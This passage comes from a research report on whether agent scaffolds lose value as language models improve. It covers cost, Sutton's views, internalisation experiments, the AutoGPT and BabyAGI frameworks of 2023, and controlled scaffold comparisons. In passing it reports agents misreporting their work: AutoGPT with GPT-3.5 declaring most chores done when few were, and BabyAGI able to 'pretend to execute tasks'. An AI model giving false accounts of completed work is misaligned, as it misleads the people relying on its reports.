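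Breunig takes this as a defeat for the bitter lesson, but that seems only half right. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and Stockfish's developers replaced human chess knowledge with a learned substitute. The episode does show that a larger model isn't always the best use of the available computation, and that careful engineering around a small one can win. In agents, the equivalent would be a small model with a good set of tools. Komesarook cites research from Meta and Harvard in which Claude Sonnet with a carefully designed scaffold outscored the larger Claude Opus on a coding benchmark, by 52.7% to 52.0%. The gap is so small that it is safer to say Sonnet matched Opus.

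The reply to the cost objection is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Raffel himself quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose a scaffold saves a team $1,000 a month in model fees, and this saving also halves every eight months. All future savings add up to about $11,500 (1,000 × 8 / ln 2), so the scaffold isn't worth building if it costs more than that. Komesarook cites a venture capital firm's estimate that the price of equivalent performance falls tenfold a year, which would cut the total to about $5,200. The totals are larger if the team runs more jobs each month or keeps moving to harder jobs that need the newest model.

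The price of computation may not keep falling as it has. Brooks objected in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing and that chips were using more power as they got faster. Nielsen agreed that the lesson would gradually lose force, but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over a few decades. If the slowdown Brooks described became severe, scaffolds that save computation would stay useful for longer.

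Other costs don't fall with the price of a model. Komesarook points out that the cost of a person's time to review a decision doesn't depend on which model made it, and neither does the time a build takes. He concludes that scaffolds which use computation to save human attention or waiting time become more valuable as computation gets cheaper. The cost objection therefore leaves the weak claim mostly intact, since any particular money-saving trick is soon obsolete, but it is a serious problem for the middle claim when the measure is cost per solved task. A company that wants the cheapest acceptable result has a reason to keep writing scaffolds for small models even if the largest ones need none.

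### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton thinks that language models fit his own lesson only in part. He told Patel that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach built on human knowledge that eventually loses out. The Tech (2026), in its account of a lecture, and Sequoia Capital's podcast both report that he called language models an example and a counterexample, because they succeeded by scaling but the finite supply of text will eventually hold them back.

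Sutton and Silver argue that imitation also limits what a system can discover. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. Sutton and Silver's main example of an alternative to imitation is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

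AlphaProof also illustrates the main reply, since it started with human proofs. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation gives a model a starting point from which RL becomes possible. He thinks nobody could have trained a system from scratch to write whole applications, because it would almost never succeed by chance and so would have nothing to learn from. He compares human text to fossil fuel, a finite resource that civilisation needed before it could build solar panels. AlphaZero learned without human games and beat AlphaGo, which started with them, but AlphaGo was already better than any person.

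Karpathy concedes a little more to Sutton. He agrees that human choices shape every stage of a language model, including the mix of RL tasks. But he thinks Go is too simple and closed a world to prove that learning from nothing would work elsewhere. He also argues that animals don't learn from nothing, since evolution lets a newborn zebra run within minutes, and he calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution". He considers language models "practically" in line with the lesson, at least compared with what came before.

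A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought Sutton and Patel had talked past each other, because Sutton had infants in mind while Patel meant science, mathematics and engineering. Most agents do the second kind of work, where starting from what people have written seems sensible. Patel still concedes that current models don't keep learning on the job and need far too much data. He expects that even if language models reach human-level AI first, the systems they then build will follow Sutton's vision.

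This weakens the use of Sutton's history as support for language-model agents, but it does not justify hand-written scaffolds, since an agent that learned everything from experience would presumably need even fewer of them. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) asks "whose knowledge is it?" When a new model makes a planner unnecessary, knowledge it absorbed from millions of writers may have replaced the knowledge of a few engineers. That is still a gain from scale, but it resembles AlphaZero's less than the slogan suggests. If useful text and human-made tasks run short, the gains that are supposed to make scaffolds obsolete could also slow.

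Sutton is also less sure than many of his followers that built-in knowledge must do harm. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, though in practice it always has been, and he speculated that this is because people get psychologically locked into their approach. If so, a scaffold is most dangerous to a team that is unwilling to delete it, and Martin's rule about making structure easy to remove deals with most of the danger. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems do research themselves, Sutton called it an observation about one 70-year period that needn't apply to the next 70 years.

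## Theory and training experiments on learning what a scaffold does

For a new model in a minimal scaffold to match an old model in an elaborate one, training has to teach the new model to do what the elaborate scaffold did. Several papers from 2026 test how far training can do this. In the most direct tests, researchers build a scaffold that helps a model, train a model on records of the scaffold in use, and then remove the scaffold.

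### What it means to internalise a scaffold

So far, "internalise" has meant learning through training to do unaided what a scaffold used to do. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. Its definition starts with a model and a slow procedure that calls the model many times. A new set of weights for the same kind of model internalises the procedure if it gives the same output as the procedure on every input and is always faster.

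One example is AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network on the results of its own compute-intensive search for the next move. The program still searched when it played, so a procedure can stay useful after a model has learned much of what it does.

Experiments on agents can't check every input, so they use a weaker standard: whether the model gets the same score without the scaffold. This standard can miss failures on unusual inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to follow a simple process, such as a running total that wraps around at a fixed number, for up to 25 steps. At first the models wrote down every intermediate result. The researchers then removed these results from the training examples a few at a time, until the models could give the final answer directly. Accuracy on unusual inputs fell steadily as the results were removed. A scaffold that checks an output file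 runs the same check on unusual files as on normal ones, but a model that has learned to do the check itself may not.

### A student the same size as its teacher

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, study scaffolds that search. Their experiments have five steps:

1. Train a small base model on correct solutions to a task.
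2. Put it in a scaffold that calls it many times. The model and scaffold together are the teacher.
3. Record the teacher's runs as text, including its wrong turns.
4. Train a student of the same size on these records, either from scratch or starting from the base model.
5. Test the student without the scaffold.

The first task is to write strings of 64 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one (a Dyck language). The second is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target on a five-by-five grid. Each task also has a harder test that differs from the training data. The bracket test uses different proportions of brackets, and the Sokoban test uses puzzles that tend to need more moves. The models have about 680,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a small language model.

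One scaffold backtracks. After the model proposes a step, a verifier estimates the chance that the model can still finish correctly, and the scaffold may retract the step. If a step cuts that chance from 80% to 20%, the scaffold retracts it with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, is A* search. It keeps a list of positions and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves so far and distance from the box to the target. The model only picks which two moves to consider from each position.

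Students trained from scratch did worse than the base model. Students that started from the base model did about as well as it and much worse than the teacher, which solved 98–99% of the Sokoban puzzles with A*. Gai and colleagues could not close this gap with up to 20 times more records, longer training, four record formats for the backtracking scaffold, or different mixtures of records and ordinary solutions.

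These teachers had a lot of help. The most accurate Sokoban verifier runs its own search to check whether the puzzle can still be solved, and A* could solve puzzles this small without any model. The gap therefore largely reflects the power of search, which Sutton would be unlikely to dispute.

### The proof about finding a path

Gai and colleagues then prove that for one kind of task, the trouble doesn't come from the training. The task is to decide whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one junction to another. The model only has to answer whether a street runs directly between two given junctions in a given direction, which it can look up in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, queries the model about the streets leading out of the newest ones, adds any new junctions to the list, and stops when it finds no more. For 1,000 junctions, it needs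 at most a million lookups and about 3,000 bits of notes.

The student sees the whole map and must answer without the scaffold. The proof that it can't always do so goes as follows:

1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit in the class TC⁰ can compute. Such a circuit also has a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and its gates can take majority votes.
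2. A short chain of thought (reasoning the model writes before it answers) doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input. For an input of a million symbols, a chain of 20 binary symbols has only about a million possible versions. A circuit can check them all at once with two extra layers.
3. Finding a route is one of the hardest problems in the class NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses the right next step. A TC⁰ circuit for finding routes would give one for every problem in NL.
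4. So if NL is not contained in TC⁰, no student of this kind can be right about every map.

Computer scientists widely believe the assumption in the last step, but no one has proved it, and the argument would no longer hold if it were false. The theorem also covers all maps as they grow without limit, so no one can use it to predict where a particular model will fail, and a student could still be right about most maps people care about.

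The theorem also doesn't cover several kinds of student, including models whose number of layers grows with the problem size and models that write a long chain of thought. With enough room, a model can write out the search step by step. For a million-symbol input, a reasoning model would exceed the theorem's limit on chain-of-thought length after a few lines.

The most important omission for agents is the command line, which would let a model in a minimal scaffold write and run a short route-finding program. The theorem compares a scaffold with no scaffold, whereas E − M compares an elaborate scaffold with a minimal one, so the theorem gives little support to a hand-written planner.

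### What happens when the student grows

Gai and colleagues next made the student more powerful relative to its task, and its gap with the teacher narrowed. The largest students overtook the teacher with the backtracking scaffold on Sokoban. With A*, the gap fell from 65 points to 13, but no student caught up.

A simpler scaffold also seemed easier to learn. On the bracket task, this scaffold deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier detects a mistake, and the model writes them again. The student learned to trigger these deletions itself. On ordinary strings it got about 97% right, compared with about 95% for the base model and 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. When the brackets came in different proportions, the best of these students reached 68%, compared with 65% for the base model and 87% for the teacher. So the student learned to backtrack, but not to detect its mistakes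 nearly as well as the verifier.

On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 of the steps in its chain of thought matched the scaffold. With fewer steps it did worse, and its accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps.

The last test uses a real language model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The scaffold calls the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom writes a solution, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one, until one remains. The largest tree takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. The student learned to write the whole record, including all the attempts and the final solution, in one pass.

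The untrained model solved about 31% of 500 test problems. The teacher reached 43.6% with 85 calls, while the student levelled off near 36%. The student recovered most of the gain from small trees, but its score fell sharply when it had to copy trees three levels deep. Adjusting more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights during training added only about two points. When the researchers used the 4-billion-parameter version as the student, it scored higher than the teacher.

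Both sides of the scaffold dispute can cite this result. For an engineer who can't change the model, the scaffold adds several points that training on the scaffold's records doesn't recover. A believer in the bitter lesson can point out that a slightly larger model eliminated the difference, and that developers keep releasing larger models.

The second reading calls for caution. The larger model is better at mathematics to begin with, so it may have beaten the teacher without learning to do what the tree does. Gai and colleagues also switched off the model's thinking mode, which lets it reason at length before answering, even though longer reasoning had helped in their arithmetic test. And a 4-billion-parameter model could have its own scaffold. The middle claim, that scaffolds as a class matter less over time, depends on whether that scaffold would help it less than the old one helped the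 smaller model.

There is some evidence that a stronger model still gains from a scaffold, though only from one that uses far more computation. It comes from QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL to write Olympiad proofs. Its developers report that their scaffold raises its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, while using about 22 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Gai and colleagues put the same model in their tree scaffold and found no clear gain from 5 to 7 calls, but a clear one from 40. A complete record of the 40-call version runs to about 1.4 million tokens, over five times what the model can read at once, so they couldn't train a student on such records and didn't try.

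### Whether the method of copying matters

Gai and colleagues trained their student models by plain imitation of finished records, partly because theorists have proved this method optimal when the student has enough capacity. Other experiments suggest that the training method matters in practice. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B learned to absorb part of their own written reasoning, so they produced shorter chains of thought and scored better. Plain imitation also shortened the chains, but the models generalised worse. The researchers conclude that learning from its own outputs (on-policy training) is important for a student.

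But some searches may be hard for any model to imitate. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies cryptarithms, number puzzles in which letters or symbols stand for digits. The base model could do the individual steps, including column arithmetic at 97–100% accuracy, but the steps it could carry out in order were enough for only 1 of 659 puzzles, because a solver has to guess and backtrack. After training on search records, every model tested wrote text that looked like a search but failed when working on its own. If the need to guess and backtrack explains the failure, a larger student model won't necessarily help, and a program that does the guessing will remain useful for longer.

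### Hints that disappear after training

A scaffold can also help a model learn without the model having to copy it. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a strategy, part of a solution or other text added to a model's prompt during RL and removed afterwards.

These hints address a weakness of a common kind of RL, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares them. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, that chance is about 8%. A hint that raises the success rate to 30% increases the chance to about 94%.

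In *AutoScaffold*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes the hints. Every ten training steps, it reads the student's successes and failures and writes or revises a strategy for each type of task. It tests each new strategy on tasks held out from training before adopting it. It also decides how often the student sees each strategy, up to half the time, so that the student also practises without help. In mathematics, it sets how much of each problem's reference solution the student sees.

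The five students had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested all of them without hints:

- On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, success rose from 86.7% with ordinary RL to 93.9%.
- On questions that require searching for information, exact answers rose from 42.1% to 46.1%.
- On competition mathematics, one student improved from 68.7% to 70.1%. A rival method with hand-designed hint levels reached 70.0%.
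- In writing code for graphics processors, correct answers rose by four points on the two easier levels and by one on the hardest.

The timing of the help mattered a great deal. On ALFWorld, a student that saw the strategies every time reached only 86.0% success, slightly below ordinary RL. Success fell to 78.6% with a fixed set of strategies published for another system. This is some of the clearest evidence that outdated help can do harm, though the harm here was to a model in training, and the fixed strategies were not meant for it.

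In one run, GPT-5.5 first wrote complete procedures, removed most of them as the student improved, and later added short reminders for the chores the student still got wrong. This is close to Chung's advice to add structure and remove it later, except that a model did both.

The gains are modest outside ALFWorld, and the students are small models learning from a far more capable teacher. At the end, the student works without the advice, but in ALFWorld it still needs code to pass its actions to the simulated house and return the results.

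### Corrections as training data

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can internalise a whole agent scaffold. Its student, Qwen3.5-9B, ends up running in a minimal scaffold modelled on mini-SWE-agent.

The researchers first had another model, Kimi K3, study the student's failures and write an elaborate scaffold for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, using simulated apps (the AppWorld benchmark), and working out which chemicals react to make a given product. The scaffolds contain special tools, written advice, and code that blocks certain mistakes. They then turned each scaffold into a guide for a supervising agent, GPT-5.6 Sol.

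The student works in the minimal scaffold while the supervising agent reads each action before it runs. The supervising agent either allows the action or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows the guide. For example, many spreadsheet tasks come with a few cells already filled in, which the student often overwrites. The elaborate scaffold doesn't let the student finish if it has overwritten them. The supervising agent instead replaces the student's attempt to finish with a command that compares the old and new files, and the student sees the result. Ye and colleagues trained the student on 1,269 of these corrected runs, usually with a separate version for each kind of work, and then removed the supervising agent and its guide.

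| Tasks solved by Qwen3.5-9B | Minimal scaffold, before training | Elaborate scaffold, before training | Minimal scaffold, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model also read 27% to 87% less text per task than the untrained model in the elaborate scaffold, because it no longer needed the long instructions and tool descriptions.

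The rise from 23.3% to 44.3% is too large to be luck, but the lead over the elaborate scaffold is less certain. On the app test, the lead is only six scenarios out of 56. On spreadsheets, two more training runs with different random seeds scored 43% and 49%. A safer conclusion is that training kept about as much improvement as the scaffold had added.

Ye and colleagues also looked for 28 habits that the untrained model showed only in the elaborate scaffold. The trained model showed them in 82.3% of the relevant cases on average. It always inspected spreadsheets before editing them, but in the app tasks it fetched complete lists of results only 40% of the time. In chemistry, where the elaborate scaffold also supplied knowledge of reactions and tools to check molecules, the trained model scored eight points below that scaffold. Habits seem easier to train into a model than facts and specialised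 programs. A single model trained on all three kinds of work averaged 35.8%, so combining them also lowered performance.

A comparison on the chemistry tasks suggests that corrections worked because they began from situations the student had got itself into and used only actions it could take. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs in the minimal scaffold left the student at 12%. When those runs came from the elaborate scaffold, the student dropped to 3%, often because it tried to use tools it no longer had. When the supervising agent saw the correct answers instead of the guide, the student reached only 15%.

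This doesn't necessarily contradict Gai and colleagues, even though a student of the same size matched its scaffolded self. Ye and colleagues' student kept the loop and the command line, so it could still run a check instead of having to work out the result itself. It also learned procedures, such as checking a file before finishing, which are much simpler than an open-ended search. And a far stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote 94% of the text the student learned from in chemistry and 13% in the app tasks.

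That help makes the result hard to extend to the strongest models, which have no stronger model to correct them, though they might be able to correct themselves. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised its own work on the chemistry tasks, with the same kind of guide, its score rose from 50% to 67% without any training. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also improved under its own supervision, from 16% to 36%, but it reached 48% with the ordinary elaborate scaffold. Ye and colleagues trained only the 9-billion-parameter model, and they expect it to keep needing at least a minimal scaffold. Some functions, such as managing a long history, are hard to turn into actions a model can learn to take.

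## The autonomous-agent frameworks of 2023

In the spring of 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, developers published several scaffolds that handled planning, self-criticism and memory for a model that was weak at all three. Some of them became very popular. Models have had more than three years to improve since then, so the scaffolds' early results and what later became of them are a historical test of the bitter lesson, though a badly controlled one.

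### AutoGPT's loop

The best known was AutoGPT (originally Auto-GPT), by the developer Toran Bruce Richards. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's README from 2023 under Richards's online name, calls it "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment". A user gave it a goal instead of a series of questions. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, describe a design that works roughly like this:

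1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the user's goal, the descriptions of the tools and relevant material from memory.
2. The model replies in a fixed format, with labelled fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, followed by a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, such as a web search, and adds the result to the conversation.
4. It saves the step in a long-term memory that it can search later.
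5. It calls the model again with the same goal, and the model writes a new plan.

In one run, the goal was to buy a two-pack of pink hair towels for less than $20 in a simulated online shop. After a search, the model wrote that the first item matched and cost $4.99. Its plan was to click on the item, review the details and buy it. The researchers had inserted a suggestion from another program to go back to the search page, and the model wrote in the criticism field that this was unnecessary. It then issued the command to click. The format called for a critique at every step, but in another run the criticism field contained only "N/A".

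Without the labelled fields and the long-term memory, this is the same loop that fixed `auth.ts`.

### BabyAGI's task queue

Yohei Nakajima, who told Fortune (2023) that he was primarily an investor and not a software developer, created BabyAGI. The original was about 140 lines of Python, according to VIPS's teaching page *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*. GitHub's *babyagi*, a copy of the early README, describes an infinite loop that takes the first task from a list and sends it to the model to carry out. The scaffold stores the result in a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. A second prompt asks the model to create new tasks based on the result and the overall objective, and a third asks it to reorder the list.

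Suppose the objective is to open a bakery. The first task might be to list the permits it needs. The second prompt could add a task to find the cost of each permit, and the third could move that task ahead of designing a logo. If the list of permits is wrong, no step in the scaffold would catch the mistake, and later tasks would build on it.

BabyAGI left the model less choice than AutoGPT did. In AutoGPT the model chose the next action, while BabyAGI's code made it execute, create and prioritise tasks in that order, however simple the job was. Fortune reported that Nakajima's first version also didn't carry out its responses. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a rebuilt version, warns that without tools it produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says the agent can "pretend to execute tasks". The original design thus had a planner and a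 memory but no way to check whether anything had worked.

### MetaGPT's company on paper

Other scaffolds of 2023 had the model play different job roles. MetaGPT, which Hong and colleagues published in August 2023, copies the structure of a software company. A user types a short request, and separate prompts make the model act as a product manager who writes the requirements, an architect who designs the program, a project manager who divides up the work, an engineer who writes the code and a tester who checks it. Each role produces a document in a set format, and the next role works from that document. ChatDev, another system from that summer, has similar roles, including a chief executive and a chief technology officer, which work through the phases of a project by talking to each other.

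MetaGPT's division of work among company roles is a clear case of the built-in human knowledge that Sutton warns about. Companies divide work among specialists partly because no one person has the time or training to do everything. That reason doesn't apply to MetaGPT, where the same model can play every role. A separate reviewer might still be useful, because a reviewer with a fresh conversation may notice faults that the writer missed. The evaluator in Rajasekaran's scaffold was still useful in 2026 for work at the edge of the model's ability, and it did not require a simulated company.

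### What researchers measured

The most useful measurement of AutoGPT comes from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for general assistants. Its 466 questions are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit on either.

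| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Across all three levels, these figures work out to about 22 correct answers for AutoGPT and 20 for GPT-4 alone. The two scores are too close to separate, even though GPT-4 alone had no tools or loop. AutoGPT answered one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly, and it took longer than a person on Level 1. By November 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, could answer about 32 questions correctly without any scaffold, more than its predecessor did in AutoGPT.

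In "GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants", Mialon and colleagues write that AutoGPT disappointed even on Level 1, the easiest questions, compared with GPT-4 alone, but their detailed results show AutoGPT scoring higher there. They suggest that its prompts and settings may be at fault and call for a new evaluation. One of them worked at AutoGPT, so the test was probably not biased against it.

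The score with plugins also needs careful interpretation, because a person did part of the planner's job by guessing which plugins would help with each question. These were usually a link reader, a browser and a calculation tool. Mialon and colleagues call this score an "oracle" estimate because others can't reproduce it.

Yang and colleagues ran the same AutoGPT design with four models. They tested it in WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products where the agent had to buy exactly the item described, and in ALFWorld, the household-chore simulation that Zhang and colleagues also used.

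| Share of tasks solved | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

With AutoGPT as the fixed scaffold, the ALFWorld score ranged from zero to nearly half depending on the model. Vicuna, an open model, couldn't write its replies in the format AutoGPT required. GPT-4 clearly beat the specially trained model on ALFWorld, but its lead on WebShop was less than one task out of 50. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that AutoGPT was ready for practical use, but they didn't run GPT-4 in a plainer loop, so their results don't measure what AutoGPT's planning and criticism added.

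### How the agents failed

Popular accounts of these agents often describe endless loops and forgotten goals, but researchers documented such failures less carefully than those accounts suggest. The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper includes logs of an agent going to the same cabinet dozens of times, but that agent is the specially trained model, not AutoGPT.

On ALFWorld, AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 ended 87% of its games, apparently by declaring the chore done, but it had done the chore correctly in only 8% of those. Claude was about as bad. GPT-4 ended 58% of its games and was right in 63% of those. The weaker models couldn't detect when a chore was finished, and AutoGPT's compulsory self-criticism evidently didn't fix that.

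When Yang and colleagues added a suggestion from the specially trained model to each prompt, GPT-4's ALFWorld score rose from 48.5% to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. GPT-3.5 got stuck on the repetitive advice, which GPT-4 often ignored. On WebShop, where the advice was better, all three working models improved. So in 2023 an imperfect scaffold could help a stronger model more than a weaker one.

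Small errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, that is 59% for five steps and 35% for ten. The drop from Level 1 to Level 2 on GAIA is consistent with this, although the harder questions also needed more tools. An agent that notices its mistakes can do better, and Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4 with plugins refine a search when the first results were poor.

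*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a competing framework, reports that it was hard to instruct AutoGPT accurately enough to do the small web tasks of the MiniWoB++ benchmark. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) warned that a script designed to run continuously could lead to a large bill for model calls. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that the general-purpose agents of the time did little beyond making lists, and that users who got working code out of BabyAGI needed a lot of trial and error.

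### What became of the projects

Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI as a September 2024 snapshot and replaced it with a new version. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the new version stores functions in a database and includes experimental agents that write new functions when the existing ones aren't enough. Nakajima says that earlier attempts to expand BabyAGI taught him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". Zunic reached a similar conclusion about browser agents in 2026. Nakajima presents his as a lesson from experience, without measurements, and warns against using the framework in production.

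AutoGPT changed direction more than once. A later README, Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT*, describes a kit for building and testing agents, with a leaderboard topped by evo.ninja, the winner of a hackathon. The project has since become a platform on which users assemble agents by connecting blocks that each do one action. The open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists about 178,000 GitHub stars for it. Stars measure interest, and AutoGPT was already popular when it answered 5% of the questions in the GAIA benchmark.

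The new AutoGPT gives the model less freedom than the old one. In 2023 the model wrote the plan, and now a person draws much of it in advance. A believer in the bitter lesson would have expected the opposite as models improved. But a business that runs the same job every day wants it to run the same way each time, and a fixed workflow is a reasonable way to get that. *Frontier Radar #1*, a 2026 newsletter on agents from The Decoder, says more generally that companies wrap automation around agents because agents aren't predictable enough.

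MetaGPT's developers kept the role-playing team and turned it into a commercial product, MGX, in 2025. Other ideas spread through software that copied them. LangChain rebuilt BabyAGI from its own components, and AgentWiki lists CrewAI and AutoGen among the frameworks that BabyAGI influenced, though such influence is hard to check.

### Were the scaffolds bad?

One explanation for the failures is that AutoGPT and BabyAGI were badly designed. The GAIA results support this to a degree. The same GPT-4 scored about three times as high with plugins as it did in AutoGPT, although a person picked the plugins. BabyAGI's first version couldn't act, which is enough to explain its failure.

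There were better scaffolds at the time. *Agents*, amazaspshumik's history of how reasoning moved from scaffolds into models, describes Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which code searches over partial solutions that the model proposes and rates. In the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 solved 4% of puzzles when it reasoned step by step and 74% with the search. On GAIA, *Eliza* (2025) reports an average of 18% for GPTSwarm, a scaffold that coordinates several agents, and 5% for AutoGPT. That comparison doesn't separate the scaffold's effect from that of the model inside it, so the Game of 24 result is clearer evidence of what a scaffold adds, though only for a narrow puzzle in which search is the whole difficulty.

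### Were the models too weak for any scaffold?

On the hardest tasks, the model itself probably limited performance. Every system that Mialon and colleagues tested scored zero on Level 3, their hardest set of tasks, including GPT-4 with a person choosing its plugins. Yang and colleagues' study of four models also shows how much the model limited performance.

By 2025 scores were much higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-4.1 answered 83 questions correctly in one scaffold and 82 in another, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 in the second. With two competent scaffolds, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold.

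These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones. They cover only a subset of the questions, and answers to the public questions have been available for years, so some may have reached the models' training data. The scaffolds had also improved. But even with these differences, an increase from about 5% to over 60% is implausibly large if better models barely mattered.

GPT-4 was too weak to be a general assistant in any scaffold researchers tried, but it could do narrower jobs with suitable help. Tree of Thoughts raised its score on a puzzle eighteenfold, and even AutoGPT solved nearly half of the ALFWorld games. The claim that the models were too weak for any scaffold is therefore not literally true.

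### Was the loop right and the rest wrong?

This explanation is the most relevant to the present, since the agents of 2026 still run a loop. The Decoder's account of current products matches the `auth.ts` example. The compulsory routine within each step has largely gone. Reasoning models plan and reconsider when they need to, whereas AutoGPT's format required both at every step. BabyAGI's separate calls for creating and ranking tasks have no obvious counterpart in a minimal scaffold.

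amazaspshumik describes an example in which a model answers a question about the weather and traffic using two tools and no orchestration loop. But the accompanying code begins with a `for` loop that calls the model, runs the tool it requests and calls the model again. The example illustrates that a believer in the bitter lesson can remove a lot and still need the loop.

The loop's survival is weaker evidence of good judgement in 2023 than it looks, because any successful agent would have kept some kind of loop. AutoGPT also didn't invent the loop, since ReAct, a research method from 2022, already had the model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation.

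Coding agents still use to-do lists and notes, so it also goes too far to call the planner and the memory simply wrong. The Decoder describes how Claude Code splits long jobs between sessions. A first agent writes a progress file and saves the initial state of the code, and later agents update both. These serve as a planner and a memory, kept in plain files that the model reads and edits with the same tools it uses for everything else. AutoGPT's plan may also have been a reasonable aid for a model that hadn't learned to plan. No one in these evaluations switched off the plan, the criticism or the memory separately, so the results don't show whether each one helped GPT-4, had no effect or got in its way.

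### One episode without a control group

The three explanations are compatible, and each accounts for some of the results. GPT-4's weakness best explains the zeros on Level 3, and AutoGPT's design probably explains much of why it scored below GPT-4 with plugins. The loop stayed in use longer than either the model or AutoGPT's design.

The episode showed that a loop, a planner and a memory around GPT-4 were not enough for a capable general agent, and that popularity among developers was a poor guide to performance. It is much weaker evidence that training replaced the old scaffolds. Better models, better scaffolds or both could explain why agents failed in 2023 and succeeded in 2025, and nobody held either one fixed. People also recall AutoGPT's failure more often than they mention scaffolds of the same age that did a narrow job well.

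A fairly cheap experiment could separate these causes. Mialon and colleagues recorded the exact version of AutoGPT they tested, so researchers could run a current model in that version and in a minimal scaffold with the same tools, using new questions that can't have been in the model's training data. If the current model did well in both, GPT-4 was the main obstacle. If it did well only in the minimal scaffold, AutoGPT's extra components hold a strong model back. Removing the plan, the criticism and the memory one at a time would then show which is responsible.

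## Controlled tests of the same model in different scaffolds

In 2026 several groups of researchers kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, a comparison that was missing in 2023. This let them measure something close to E − M, the gain from an elaborate scaffold over a minimal one. On some benchmarks this gain shrinks as models improve, as believers in the bitter lesson expect, but on others it grows.

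### Ten models, two scaffolds and three benchmarks

*Beyond the Model*, which follows the Qwen and DeepSeek families from weak to strong models, has the best design for this question. It compares mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on three kinds of work. In SWE-bench Pro, the agent must fix real reported problems, usually by changing only a few functions in existing code. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way, often in tens of thousands of lines. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks in which the agent uses an existing code repository and must work out the steps for each one itself.

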